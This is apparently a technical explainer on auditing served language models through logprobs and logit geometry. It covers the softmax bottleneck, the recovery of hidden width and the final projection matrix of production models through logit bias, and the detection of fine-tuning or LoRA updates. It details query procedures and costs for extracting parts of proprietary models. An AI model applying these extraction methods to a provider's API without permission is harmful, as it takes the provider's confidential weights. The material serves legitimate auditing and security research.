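# Using token log-probabilities and logit geometry to detect hidden changes to a served language model

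## How a language model's last layer produces log-probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, a sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Most people use the largest models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send a prompt to a provider's servers and get text back. Some APIs also return logprobs, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities.

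A customer of such a service cannot inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The provider can retrain the model, compress it or interfere with its computation while it runs, without changing the product name. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) lists eight components that jointly determine what a deployed system returns, including the base weights, hidden instructions, retrieved documents and sampler settings. An outside observer sees only their combined effect. Logprobs narrow down the possible causes more than text does, because they carry traces of the model's last matrix multiplication.

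### From the residual stream to the logits

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. At every position in the text, the network keeps a vector of d numbers, where d is the hidden width. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. The vector at the top of the stack is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added. Elhage and colleagues point out that an addition persists unless a later layer cancels it. This also applies to any vector that a provider adds to the residual stream from outside the network.

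Call the final residual vector x. Before the model turns it into predictions, it normalises it. The common method is root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

x̂ = x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The length of x̂ is very close to √d regardless of the length of x, so this step keeps the vector's direction and discards its length. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and, in some designs, adds a learned offset β. This gives the final hidden state, h = γ ⊙ x̂ + β, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

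An older method, layer normalisation, also subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that models could do without the subtraction and measured running times 7% to 64% shorter at comparable accuracy. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) notes that the two methods agree exactly on any vector whose entries already average zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use RMSNorm. The choice makes little difference to most of what follows, but the fixed length matters for one test, the ellipse signature that Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) describe in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*.

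The last weight matrix, the unembedding matrix W, now turns h into one raw score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits:

ℓ = Wh

W has v rows and d columns, where v is the vocabulary size. Each row belongs to one token, and that token's logit is the dot product of its row with h. In practice v is far larger than d. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has a hidden width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 and 128,256, according to *VASAE* (2026), an interpretability paper that uses both models. The ratio of v to d is even higher in the two open-weight models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which have a residual stream of 2,880 entries and 201,088 logits, or about 70 logits for every entry of h.

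The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the logarithm of each probability is the logprob:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Z

Z is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so it has the same value for every token at a given step. The logprobs are therefore the logits with the same number subtracted from each.

### The softmax bottleneck

A list of v logits is a point in a space of v dimensions, and one might expect a model to be able to reach any point in it. It can't, and the proof takes two lines:

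1. Multiplying W by h gives ℓ = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …, with one term for each of the d columns w of W.
2. Every logit vector is thus a weighted sum of the same d vectors, and such sums fill a subspace of dimension at most d. ∎

For Llama 3.1 8B, the logit subspace, the set of all vectors that W can produce, has at most 4,096 dimensions out of 128,256, or about 3%. The proof holds for any hidden state h, so the logits stay in this subspace whether h comes from an unusual prompt, retrained lower layers, or a computation that someone tampered with in a middle layer. This is the basic reason why steering a model's activations usually leaves the subspace unchanged.

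Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, named this limit the softmax bottleneck and treated it as a defect. They considered a table of the true logprobs of a language, with a row for every context and a column for every token. A model with a softmax output has to reproduce this table, up to one constant per row, as the product of a matrix of hidden states and the matrix W. Such a product has rank (the number of linearly independent rows) at most d. If the rank of the true table exceeds d + 1, no setting of the weights gives the right logprobs for every context.

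Yang and colleagues conceded that it would be difficult to prove rigorously that real language has such a high rank, since nobody has access to the true distribution, so they argued from performance instead. They built a model that escapes the limit and reached a perplexity of 47.69 on Penn Treebank, a standard text benchmark, where the previous best was 51.1. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. This evidence is indirect and comes from small recurrent networks, but an auditor doesn't need it, because the limit on the model's outputs follows from the shape of W alone.

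Their model escapes the limit by computing several softmax distributions from several hidden vectors and averaging the probabilities. The logarithm of such an average is not a linear function of the hidden vectors, so the rank can rise above d. They also tried averaging the hidden vectors before multiplying by W, and showed that the limit still holds because the average is just another hidden vector. An operation must therefore come after W to take the logits out of the subspace.

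Some models have an operation of the latter kind built in. Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, replaces each logit ℓᵢ with c·tanh(ℓᵢ/c), which keeps it between −c and c. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes this "soft-capping" as a guard against runaway logits in training and gives 30 as the default value of c. The capped logits lie on a curved surface, so the two-line proof covers only the logits before the cap. The curvature is slight when the logits are much smaller than c. To undo the cap exactly, an auditor needs both c and log Z, and the API does not return log Z.

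### Centring

The missing log Z looks like an obstacle for ordinary models too, since it changes from prompt to prompt and the subspace argument is about logits. Subtracting the mean removes it. Because log Z is the same for every token, it appears once in each logprob and once in their average, and the two cancel:

log pᵢ − mean(log p) = (ℓᵢ − log Z) − (mean(ℓ) − log Z) = ℓᵢ − mean(ℓ)

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the logprobs are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Subtracting their mean of −1.41 gives 1, 0 and −1, and centring the original logits in the same way gives the same values. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, logprobs and centred values.

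*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses this operation under its statistical name, the centred log-ratio transform. Centring is linear, so the centred logits also lie in a subspace of dimension at most d, spanned by the centred columns of W. Using raw logprobs instead may give a count one dimension too high, because log Z varies and shifts every token's logprob by the same amount.

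The mean logit cannot be recovered from logprobs. Stollenwerk and colleagues show that it equals the dot product of h with the average row of W, so the missing information is a component that all rows share. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. They subtract the same vector from every row of W, which shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In their numerical check on models without a cap, the predictions before and after agreed to within a divergence of about 10⁻⁹. A provider could change every row of W in this way, and the change would be undetectable from logprobs and make no difference to users.

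Taking the mean requires the logprobs of the whole vocabulary. An auditor who has only a few can still subtract one logprob from another to get the difference between the two tokens' logits. A list of k logprobs therefore yields k − 1 independent logit differences.

### Where a hidden change can sit

A prompt enters the network, the layers build up x, normalisation turns x into h, W turns h into logits, and the softmax turns logits into probabilities. A provider can make changes at any of these steps. The table lists the changes in the same order, with those that can affect several steps in the middle.

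| Change | What the provider does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | Places instructions that the user cannot see before the user's text | The input, and through it h |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the residual stream, or fixes the value of a feature (a direction that stands for some concept) there, during inference and without changing any weight | The residual stream, and through it h |
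| Directional ablation | Removes one direction from the residual stream, so that the activations have no component along it | The residual stream, and through it h |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | Fine-tunes the model by adding a low-rank correction to chosen weight matrices | The chosen matrices, which may or may not include W |
| Full fine-tuning | Continues training with all the weights free to move | Every layer, and W |
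| Quantisation | Stores weights with fewer bits, which rounds their values | The layers, and W if the provider includes it |
| Edited unembedding | Alters entries of W directly | W |
| Logit bias | Adds a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax | The logits, after W |

Where LoRA and quantisation act in the computation of the logits depends on a choice the provider seldom announces. A LoRA correction is the product AB of two matrices with a small inner dimension r. If it is applied to the output matrix W, the result is W + AB, which changes the columns that span the subspace containing the logits. If it is applied only to matrices in the lower layers, it affects the logits only through the final hidden state h.

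Quantisation often leaves W unchanged. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models with 4.25 bits per parameter for the mixture-of-experts weights, which make up more than 90% of the total and sit in the layers below W. Kadav and colleagues report that practical recipes often keep the last matrix at higher precision because no later layer can compensate for its errors. To test the effect of quantising it, they rounded only the last matrix to 4 bits and measured how far the predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. With simple rounding to the nearest value, the divergence was 1.23 for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and 0.012 for Gemma 4. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.65 to 40.57, which any user might notice, while Gemma 4's text would probably look the same. Rounding W will in general tilt the subspace in both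 cases, so logit geometry could reveal the change even when the text doesn't.

### The auditor's question and the two kinds of access

An auditor compares the served model with a reference model, meaning the known, unmodified model or an earlier recording of its outputs. The auditor checks whether the served model still matches the reference and, if it doesn't, which step on the path has changed.

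Camargo argues that outputs alone cannot show whether a provider adjusted a model's logits or served a different model. Suppose the base model gives a distribution P for some prompt and the provider wants to serve a distribution Q. Adding log(Q/P) to each token's logit produces exactly Q, but a different model with no such adjustment might also have produced Q. The argument is sound for a single prompt. However, Camargo allows that "additional assumptions" could distinguish the two explanations, and the softmax bottleneck supplies one such assumption. A rule that adjusts the logits differently for every prompt can easily yield outputs that together span far more than d dimensions, which no ordinary model of width d could produce. Enough logprobs can therefore exclude explanations that text leaves open. They can't exclude every alternative this way, because hidden prompts, steering and retrained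 lower layers all act through h and put the logits in the same subspace.

The API's output limits how much of this an auditor can use. With full-vocabulary access, the auditor can centre all v logprobs for a given step and check whether they lie in the reference subspace. With top-k access, the API returns logprobs for only the k most probable tokens, where k is perhaps five.

The logits of k tokens depend on only k rows of W. When k is no larger than the model's width d, those rows are usually linearly independent, so any k values satisfy the linear constraint. Five logprobs from a model of width 4,096 would therefore fit the subspace of almost any other model equally well. The test can distinguish models only when the auditor has logprobs for more than d tokens on the same prompt. With fewer, the auditor can only compare the values themselves with the reference, prompt by prompt.

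A customer who sees values for only the top few tokens can sometimes recover the full vector, because some APIs have let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The customer uses the bias to push different tokens into the top few on each query, then combines the results.

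## Recovering the hidden width and logit subspace of production models

In March 2024, two research groups independently published this method and applied it to OpenAI's commercial models. Finlayson and colleagues presented it as a way for customers to hold providers to account, while Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, presented it as an attack on providers' secrets and proposed defences. According to a companion web page with the same title (2024), Carlini's group had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. They notified the affected companies that December. They also got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights, and OpenAI checked their results. Finlayson and colleagues report no such check, which makes their main estimate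 harder to judge.

### Rebuilding a full vector from a few logprobs

At the time, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for at most the five most probable tokens. It also had a logit-bias option, which let a customer add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. Customers used it, for example, to block unwanted words.

When a customer uses a large bias to bring a token into the top five, the logprob that comes back is not yet the original one, because raising a logit also changes Z. Finlayson and colleagues get around this by leaving the most probable token unbiased and using it as a reference. Their procedure for one prompt is:

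1. Send the prompt without any bias. Record the most probable token, m, and its logprob, log pₘ.
2. Send the same prompt with a bias b on k − 1 other tokens, where k is the number of logprobs the API returns. If b exceeds every gap between two logits, the top k now consists of these k − 1 tokens and m.
3. Compute the original logprob of each biased token i from the new values, log p′ᵢ and log p′ₘ.
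4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other tokens until none remain.

The formula for step 3 follows from the definition of a logprob. If Z′ is the sum after biasing, then

log p′ᵢ = ℓᵢ + b − log Z′

log p′ₘ = ℓₘ − log Z′

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes Z′ and leaves ℓᵢ − ℓₘ + b. Without the bias, the logprobs of the same two tokens differ by ℓᵢ − ℓₘ. Therefore:

log pᵢ = log p′ᵢ − log p′ₘ − b + log pₘ

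Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the API returns only two logprobs. The unbiased query gives −0.41 for the first token. With a bias of 10 on the third token, the API returns about −0.0005 for the third and −8.0005 for the first. The formula gives −0.0005 + 8.0005 − 10 − 0.41 = −2.41, which is the third token's true logprob.

Each biased query that returns k logprobs yields k − 1 new values, so a full vector over a vocabulary of v tokens takes v/(k − 1) queries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and five logprobs per query, a single prompt takes 25,000 queries.

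A variant biases all k tokens and needs only v/k queries. Without a reference token, it has to rely on the probability left for the unbiased tokens. When the bias is large, this probability is so close to zero that it is lost to rounding. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits to 23 bits of precision with the reference-token method, using a quarter of a query per logit. The variant reached only 11.5 bits. It also took more queries, 0.64 per logit, because they sometimes had to adjust the bias and query again.

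Another problem was that OpenAI's API could return different values for the same query. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the provider was running several copies of the model on different hardware. They therefore left two tokens unbiased in every query. The difference between those tokens' logprobs doesn't depend on the bias but varied between copies, so they could use it to identify which copy had answered. This raises the average number of queries to nv/(k − 2), where n is the number of copies. With four copies, the number rises from 25,000 to about 133,000.

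The reconstruction also works under much tighter restrictions. Carlini and colleagues showed that if the API returns only the top token's logprob and allows no bias except −1, a customer can penalise another token and measure how much the top token's probability rises. This rise gives the penalised token's probability to about 6 bits of precision. If the API returns no logprobs but still accepts a bias, the customer can search for the bias at which a token just becomes the model's first choice. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the top logit. Carlini and colleagues' best method without logprobs needed 3.7 queries per logit and reached 18 bits of precision.

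### Counting dimensions with singular values

To estimate the hidden width d, the customer needs full output vectors for many prompts. The centred vectors form the columns of a matrix L. Every column lies in the logit subspace, so L has at most d linearly independent columns, however many prompts the customer uses. The customer can add prompts until the number of independent columns stops rising, then take that number as the estimate of d.

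Real outputs contain rounding errors, so the extra columns are never exactly dependent on the others. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool, handles this by finding a set of perpendicular directions and giving each one a singular value, which measures how far the columns extend in that direction. Points scattered over a tabletop, measured from its centre, have two large singular values and a third close to zero, because they barely extend upwards. In the same way, a model of width d gives d substantial singular values, followed by tiny ones that come from rounding. Carlini and colleagues locate the drop between the two groups by sorting the values by size and finding the largest ratio between neighbours.

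Finlayson and colleagues validated the test on Pythia, a family of open models whose widths are public. Using one-token prompts on models with widths from 512 to 1,024, they found that the singular values dropped exactly at the known width each time. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues saw no drop with fewer than 2,048 prompts, since n outputs can't span more than n dimensions. With more prompts, the number of substantial singular values stayed at about 2,048. They tested six open models, the largest being Meta's LLaMA 65B with a width of 8,192, and five of the six estimates were within one of the true width.

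The exception was GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768 but for which the test gave 757. Carlini and colleagues found that the model's final hidden states spanned only 757 dimensions at the default precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, though about a dozen were very weak. The test therefore measures how many dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than its nominal width.

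A provider can also deliberately make a model's hidden width appear larger than it is. Carlini and colleagues added columns to the output projection matrix W and multiplied them by random noise small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. This made GPT-2 small appear to have a hidden width of 1,024.

A customer who wants only the width can skip most of the queries, because any subset of more than d tokens shows the same drop as the full vocabulary. For a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 and five logprobs per query, this cuts the total from about 100 million queries to about 4 million.

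### The widths that OpenAI confirmed

Carlini and colleagues tried their attack on five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. They used the reference-token method and added an even stronger bias on one token, which forced the model to repeat it. Each repetition makes the text one token longer, and the API returns logprobs at every step, so a single query covers several different prompts.

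| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the group not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo figures, but it had already retired the other three models. OpenAI's confirmation is the best evidence that the method works on a commercial service, since it had not previously confirmed the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002. The estimates in the last column are for models whose last layer the group did not extract, to protect the weights.

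The outputs also showed which kind of normalisation a model used. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which removes one dimension, but the offset β usually restores it. Subtracting the average output from every output cancels β, so the number of dimensions measured falls by one. With RMSNorm, which removes no dimension, the same subtraction leaves the number unchanged. For ada and babbage it fell by one, as expected of models that inherited most of their architecture from GPT-2, which uses layer normalisation.

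### The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues ran the test on another version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, in February 2024. The singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs dropped between indices 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096 (2¹²) because designers traditionally choose powers of two. They also expected the raw figure to be too high, because a corrupted output generally lies outside the subspace and adds a dimension. If 504 of the outputs were corrupted, a model of width 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

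Finlayson and colleagues are right about the direction of the error, but corrupted outputs would explain the whole gap only if there were between 504 and 554 of them, or 8% to 9% of the total. They offer no independent evidence of so many errors. Such errors should also produce two drops in the singular values, one at 4,096, where the genuine dimensions end, and another where the spurious ones end, because the spurious values would probably differ in size from the genuine ones. Finlayson and colleagues describe only one drop.

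The appeal to powers of two is also weak, because OpenAI has evidently used other widths. GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600, and the gpt-oss models have a width of 2,880. Carlini's group found a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, which has the same vocabulary size as gpt-3.5-turbo.

*Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, proposes 4,608 instead and gives about even odds that this is the true width. The post describes 4,608, which is 9 × 512, as an ideal width for Nvidia's A100 chip, because the chip divides a matrix multiplication among 108 processing units and 108 is also a multiple of 9.

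The hardware argument is suggestive at most. A simpler reason to favour 4,608 is that designers nearly always choose a multiple of a fairly large power of two, even when the width isn't itself a power of two. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, round their width estimates to multiples of 128 for this reason. The only multiple of 128 between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608. That width would also require at most 42 corrupted outputs, which is much more plausible than 504.

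This evidence makes 4,608 a better guess than 4,096, but the measurement supports only a width of roughly 4,600 or somewhat less. In their 2025 paper on ellipse signatures, Finlayson and colleagues list 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo and label it an upper limit. Even that limit isn't strict, since the count can fall a little short of the nominal width, as it does for GPT-2 small. The two widths OpenAI confirmed privately would help settle the matter, although they belong to other versions of the model.

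Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models of width 4,096 have about that many. This inference is even less certain than the width estimate, because it depends on that estimate and also assumes a typical number of layers. They acknowledge that the total parameter count could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token.

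### Estimating the width without logit bias

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini's group contacted them. Both 2024 methods fail when a provider removes the logit bias. Ellis and colleagues asked what a customer could still learn from an API that returns only the logprob of the token it has just sampled.

NightVision sends thousands of strange prompts that mix scripts, emoji and Braille, because these make a model spread its probability over many tokens. It samples each prompt up to a million times and records the logprob of every token that comes up. It then discards prompts and tokens until every remaining token has a logprob for every remaining prompt, and looks for the drop in the resulting table. The table needs more than d tokens and more than d prompts, which is why the method takes so many samples.

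Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models that they ran themselves. The estimated width was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12, with an average error of 23%. To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini's method. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose width is 4,096, even the largest budget of about 800 billion tokens was too small to produce a drop near the right place. The two candidate widths for gpt-3.5-turbo differ by 12.5%, so a method with this average error could not reliably tell them apart.

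### What the outputs reveal about W

With logit bias available, a customer can recover the logit subspace as well as the hidden width d. Any d linearly independent outputs form a basis of this subspace, so every other output is a weighted sum of them. To get the full vector for a new prompt, the customer measures the logprobs of about d tokens, solves a system of linear equations for the weights, and computes the remaining logprobs from the basis. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, this takes about 800 queries instead of 20,000. Several customers could share one basis, so only one of them would have to collect it.

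The subspace is the column space of W, and it doesn't determine W. Let G be any invertible d-by-d matrix. A model with the matrix WG and the hidden state G⁻¹h produces the same logits as the original:

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can extract the final projection matrix W exactly from a transformer's outputs, because adjusting the earlier layers can always compensate for some changes to W. A customer who sees only outputs can't tell the original model from the adjusted one. The recovered matrix therefore differs from W by an unknown transformation G. The normalisation step limits G to rotations and reflections, but the group had no efficient way to exploit this.

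Their attack on ada and babbage thus recovered WG for an unknown G. To check the result, they looked for the G that best aligned the extracted matrix with the real weights, which left a typical error of at most 0.0007 per entry. For comparison, in their tests on open models, a randomly initialised matrix differed from the real weights by about 0.02.

Since G is unknown, the customer can't find the lengths of W's rows or the angles between them, and so can't tell how similar two tokens are in the model's representation. The customer can still detect relations that every invertible linear transformation preserves. For instance, if one token's row is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. That logit can never exceed the largest of the others, so the model will never rank this token strictly first. Finlayson and colleagues point out that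 a customer can find such tokens from the subspace alone.

The method recovers no weights from the layers before W. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to those layers, which are nonlinear. Each full output does give the customer the final hidden state, but in the unknown coordinates G⁻¹h. These coordinates change with every prompt, while the subspace depends only on W, so an auditor who has recorded the subspace once can use it to identify the model later.

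## What a changed or unchanged subspace says about a model update

The most direct way to use a recorded subspace is to measure how far a new output from the served model lies from it. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) tried this on Pythia-70m, a small open model with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304. Pythia suits this test because its developers saved a checkpoint, or copy of the weights, every 1,000 training steps (*Pythia*, 2023). Neighbouring checkpoints resemble a served model before and after an update.

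### The checkpoint test

The test has three steps:

1. Collect outputs from one checkpoint until they span its logit subspace, and make them the columns of a matrix L.
2. Take a single output ℓ from the checkpoint at step 120,000 and find the weights x that bring Lx as close as possible to ℓ. This is an ordinary least-squares fit.
3. Measure the length of the remainder, ℓ − Lx. This residual is zero if ℓ lies in the subspace.

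Finlayson and colleagues repeated the fit with matrices from many checkpoints. Only the checkpoint at step 120,000 left almost no residual. The checkpoints just before and after it did not fit, and neither did checkpoints from similar Pythia models. The auditor doesn't need to know which prompt produced ℓ.

Many updates a provider might make are much smaller than a thousand steps of pretraining. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) trained a Pythia-70m checkpoint for one more step on one document, which moved no weight by more than about 0.0001. They found that the new unembedding matrix W could produce none of 100 full-vocabulary rankings taken from the original checkpoint. One step therefore changes W measurably, at least for someone who holds the exact weights, but the change is harder to detect for an auditor who sees only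 rounded logprobs.

### Why two subspaces rarely share an output

Two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always meet in a line. In four dimensions, they can meet only at the origin. In general, the dimension of the overlap equals the sum of the two dimensions minus the dimension of the space they span together. Two unrelated subspaces of dimension 512 together span 1,024 dimensions, well below the 50,304 available, so their overlap has dimension 512 + 512 − 1,024 = 0. The only output they share is the zero vector, which after centring means every token is equally likely.

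Checkpoints of the same model are related, so their subspaces may lie close together, but they still rarely share an output. Even if two subspaces overlapped in 511 of their 512 dimensions, a shared output would need a component of exactly zero along the remaining dimension, and there is no reason to expect that of a typical output.

A small update leaves only a small residual. If an update turns W into W + ΔW, a new output is Wh + ΔWh. Wh lies in the old subspace, so the residual can't be longer than ΔWh. For example, a model with three tokens and a width of one might have the column (1, 0, −1) as its W, which an update changes to (1, 0.1, −1.1). With h = 2, the new output is (2, 0.2, −2.2), and the closest point in the old subspace is (2.1, 0, −2.1). The residual has a length of about 0.24, compared with about 3 for the output. With a smaller update, the residual could be impossible to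 distinguish from the API's rounding errors. An auditor therefore has to measure the residuals of the unchanged model first and treat only clearly larger ones as evidence of a change.

### Four possible readings

Finlayson and colleagues turned the test into a guide to updates. The auditor compares the logits for fixed prompts and, separately, the subspace.

| Logits | Subspace | Proposed reading |
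|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | Changed hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

An auditor can conclude "no update" only for the prompts they sent. A provider can add a hidden prompt for some customers or topics without affecting any other requests. Logits also vary slightly between servers, so "unchanged" has to mean "within the usual variation".

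The guide's second row should also list steering, directional ablation and quantisation of the lower layers, which change h and leave W unchanged. An auditor who finds changed logits in an unchanged subspace can conclude that the change is probably below W, but needs other evidence to identify it.

The best experimental support for this row comes from *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024), which describes a method for developers to prove that someone is serving a stolen copy of their model. The developer keeps W as a fingerprint, queries the suspect model and measures the distance of its outputs from the subspace of W. If the API returns probabilities, the developer centres their logarithms and adds a column of ones to W, because centring shifts every logit by the same amount.

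Yang and Wu tested this on a version of Google's Gemma with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000. They used LoRA to fine-tune either the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers or W itself. They did so on two datasets, SAMSum (dialogues with summaries) and Alpaca (instructions with answers). The table gives average distances over 300 outputs and, from a second test, the number of dimensions that the new outputs add to the original subspace.

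| Suspect model | Distance from the original subspace | Added dimensions, SAMSum | Added dimensions, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Gemma | 0.00008 | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA on attention, ranks 16 to 64 | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA on W, rank 16 | 680,000 to 730,000 | 11 | 16 |
| LoRA on W, rank 32 | 670,000 to 690,000 | 12 | 21 |
| LoRA on W, rank 64 | 690,000 to 760,000 | 11 | 22 |
| "Gemma-2" | 550,000 | 300 | 300 |

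The models with adapted attention layers are indistinguishable from the original, as the equation ℓ = Wh predicts. The large distances are harder to interpret. A Euclidean distance of 700,000 over 256,000 tokens would mean an error of about 1,400 per logit, which is implausibly large. Yang and Wu may have reported the sum of squared errors instead, which would give a more believable 1.7 or so per logit. Either way, the gap between adapted and unadapted W is very large.

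### When LoRA changes the subspace

The third row holds only if the provider applies LoRA to W, which is not the usual practice. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, adapted only attention weights, and in most experiments only the query and value matrices. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the same two matrices as typical default targets for common model families. Even the "all-linear" setting excludes the output layer, according to the documentation of MindNLP, which offers a version of Hugging Face's adapter library. But some services make it easy to include W. For example, Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.LoraConfig* lists a separate switch for training the unembedding.

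*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents TinyChange, a benchmark of small model changes. The benchmark's LoRA variants also adapt only attention matrices, so they leave the subspace unchanged. An auditor using the four readings would put all of them in the second row, where most LoRA updates in practice probably belong too.

For the cases in which LoRA does reach W, Finlayson and colleagues suggested a way to recognise it. The auditor collects d independent outputs before the update, L, and d after it, L′, and looks for matrices that satisfy

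WH = L and (W + AB)H′ = L′

where AB is a correction of small rank r. They left an efficient algorithm for finding such a decomposition to future work, and nobody appears to have published one under that description since. However, an auditor who only wants the smallest possible r can get it from standard linear algebra. Put L and L′ side by side and compute the rank of the combined matrix. Every column lies in the space spanned by the columns of W and the r columns of A, so the rank is at most d + r.

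The converse also holds. Suppose the combined rank is d + s.

1. The two subspaces then share d − s dimensions. Let C be a basis of the shared part. Add s columns D to get a basis [C D] of the old subspace, and s columns D′ to get a basis [C D′] of the new one.
2. The second basis equals the first plus [0 D′−D], which has rank at most s.
3. L and L′ are these two bases multiplied by invertible matrices. Changing coordinates turns the bases into W and W + AB, with a correction of rank at most s. ∎

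The smallest r for which a decomposition exists is therefore the combined rank minus d. Finding r doesn't recover the provider's A and B, because the transformation G is still unknown. It also misses any part of the correction that only rearranges directions within the old subspace, although a correction rarely does this when v is far larger than d.

Yang and Wu's count of added dimensions is essentially this calculation with a known W. Knowing W means the auditor needs far fewer new outputs, only somewhat more than the rank of the correction. However, their printed algorithm counts every output outside the subspace rather than every added dimension. Run as printed, it would give a number close to 300 for any model with an adapted W, and either 0 or 300 for a uniform shift. The reported values make sense only as dimensions, so Yang and Wu presumably ran a rank calculation and described it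 wrongly.

Yang and Wu conclude that the number of added dimensions is close to the LoRA rank. That is true at rank 16, but at rank 64 the outputs added at most 22 dimensions, one of which comes from centring. Yang and Wu attribute this to fine-tuning needing only a few directions, but the weaker directions may instead have fallen below the error threshold they used. In either case, an auditor should treat the number of added dimensions as a lower bound on the rank.

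Updates other than LoRA can produce a low-rank change. If a provider edits the rows of W for ten tokens, ΔW has ten nonzero rows, so its rank is at most ten. A very short run of ordinary fine-tuning can also produce a low-rank change. For each training token, the gradient on W is the product of one column and one row, (p − y)hᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y marks the correct token. Plain gradient descent on 50 tokens therefore changes W by a matrix of rank at most 50. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales each entry separately, so the change is generally no longer low-rank.

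### When the whole subspace changes

The model that Yang and Wu call "Gemma-2" added as many dimensions as the 300 outputs allowed. With 3,000 outputs, the count rose to 2,052, about the full width of the model. "Gemma-2" is probably Gemma 1.1, because Yang and Wu describe it as a new version with the same structure and a novel training method, and Google's *Gemma Model Card* describes Gemma 1.1 in nearly the same words, as an update trained with a new form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yang and Wu conclude that the model had undergone either extensive fine-tuning or training from scratch, but the subspace can't show which.

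Rounding errors can look like a full fine-tune. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts the singular values of a fine-tuning update that exceed 1% of the largest, and gets 97% of full rank. The difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, gives 99.6%. Quantising W adds a small error to nearly every entry, so that change will usually have full rank too. An auditor who read the fourth row literally would report a full fine-tune when the provider had only quantised the last layer.

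A LoRA update can also change the subspace throughout if it trains the output layer in full. Hugging Face documents an option that does this alongside a low-rank adapter elsewhere in the model, and the provider would still call it a LoRA update.

### Frozen and tied unembeddings

The auditor's result still falls in the second row if the provider keeps W frozen and retrains every layer below it, or even trains an entirely new network to feed an old W.

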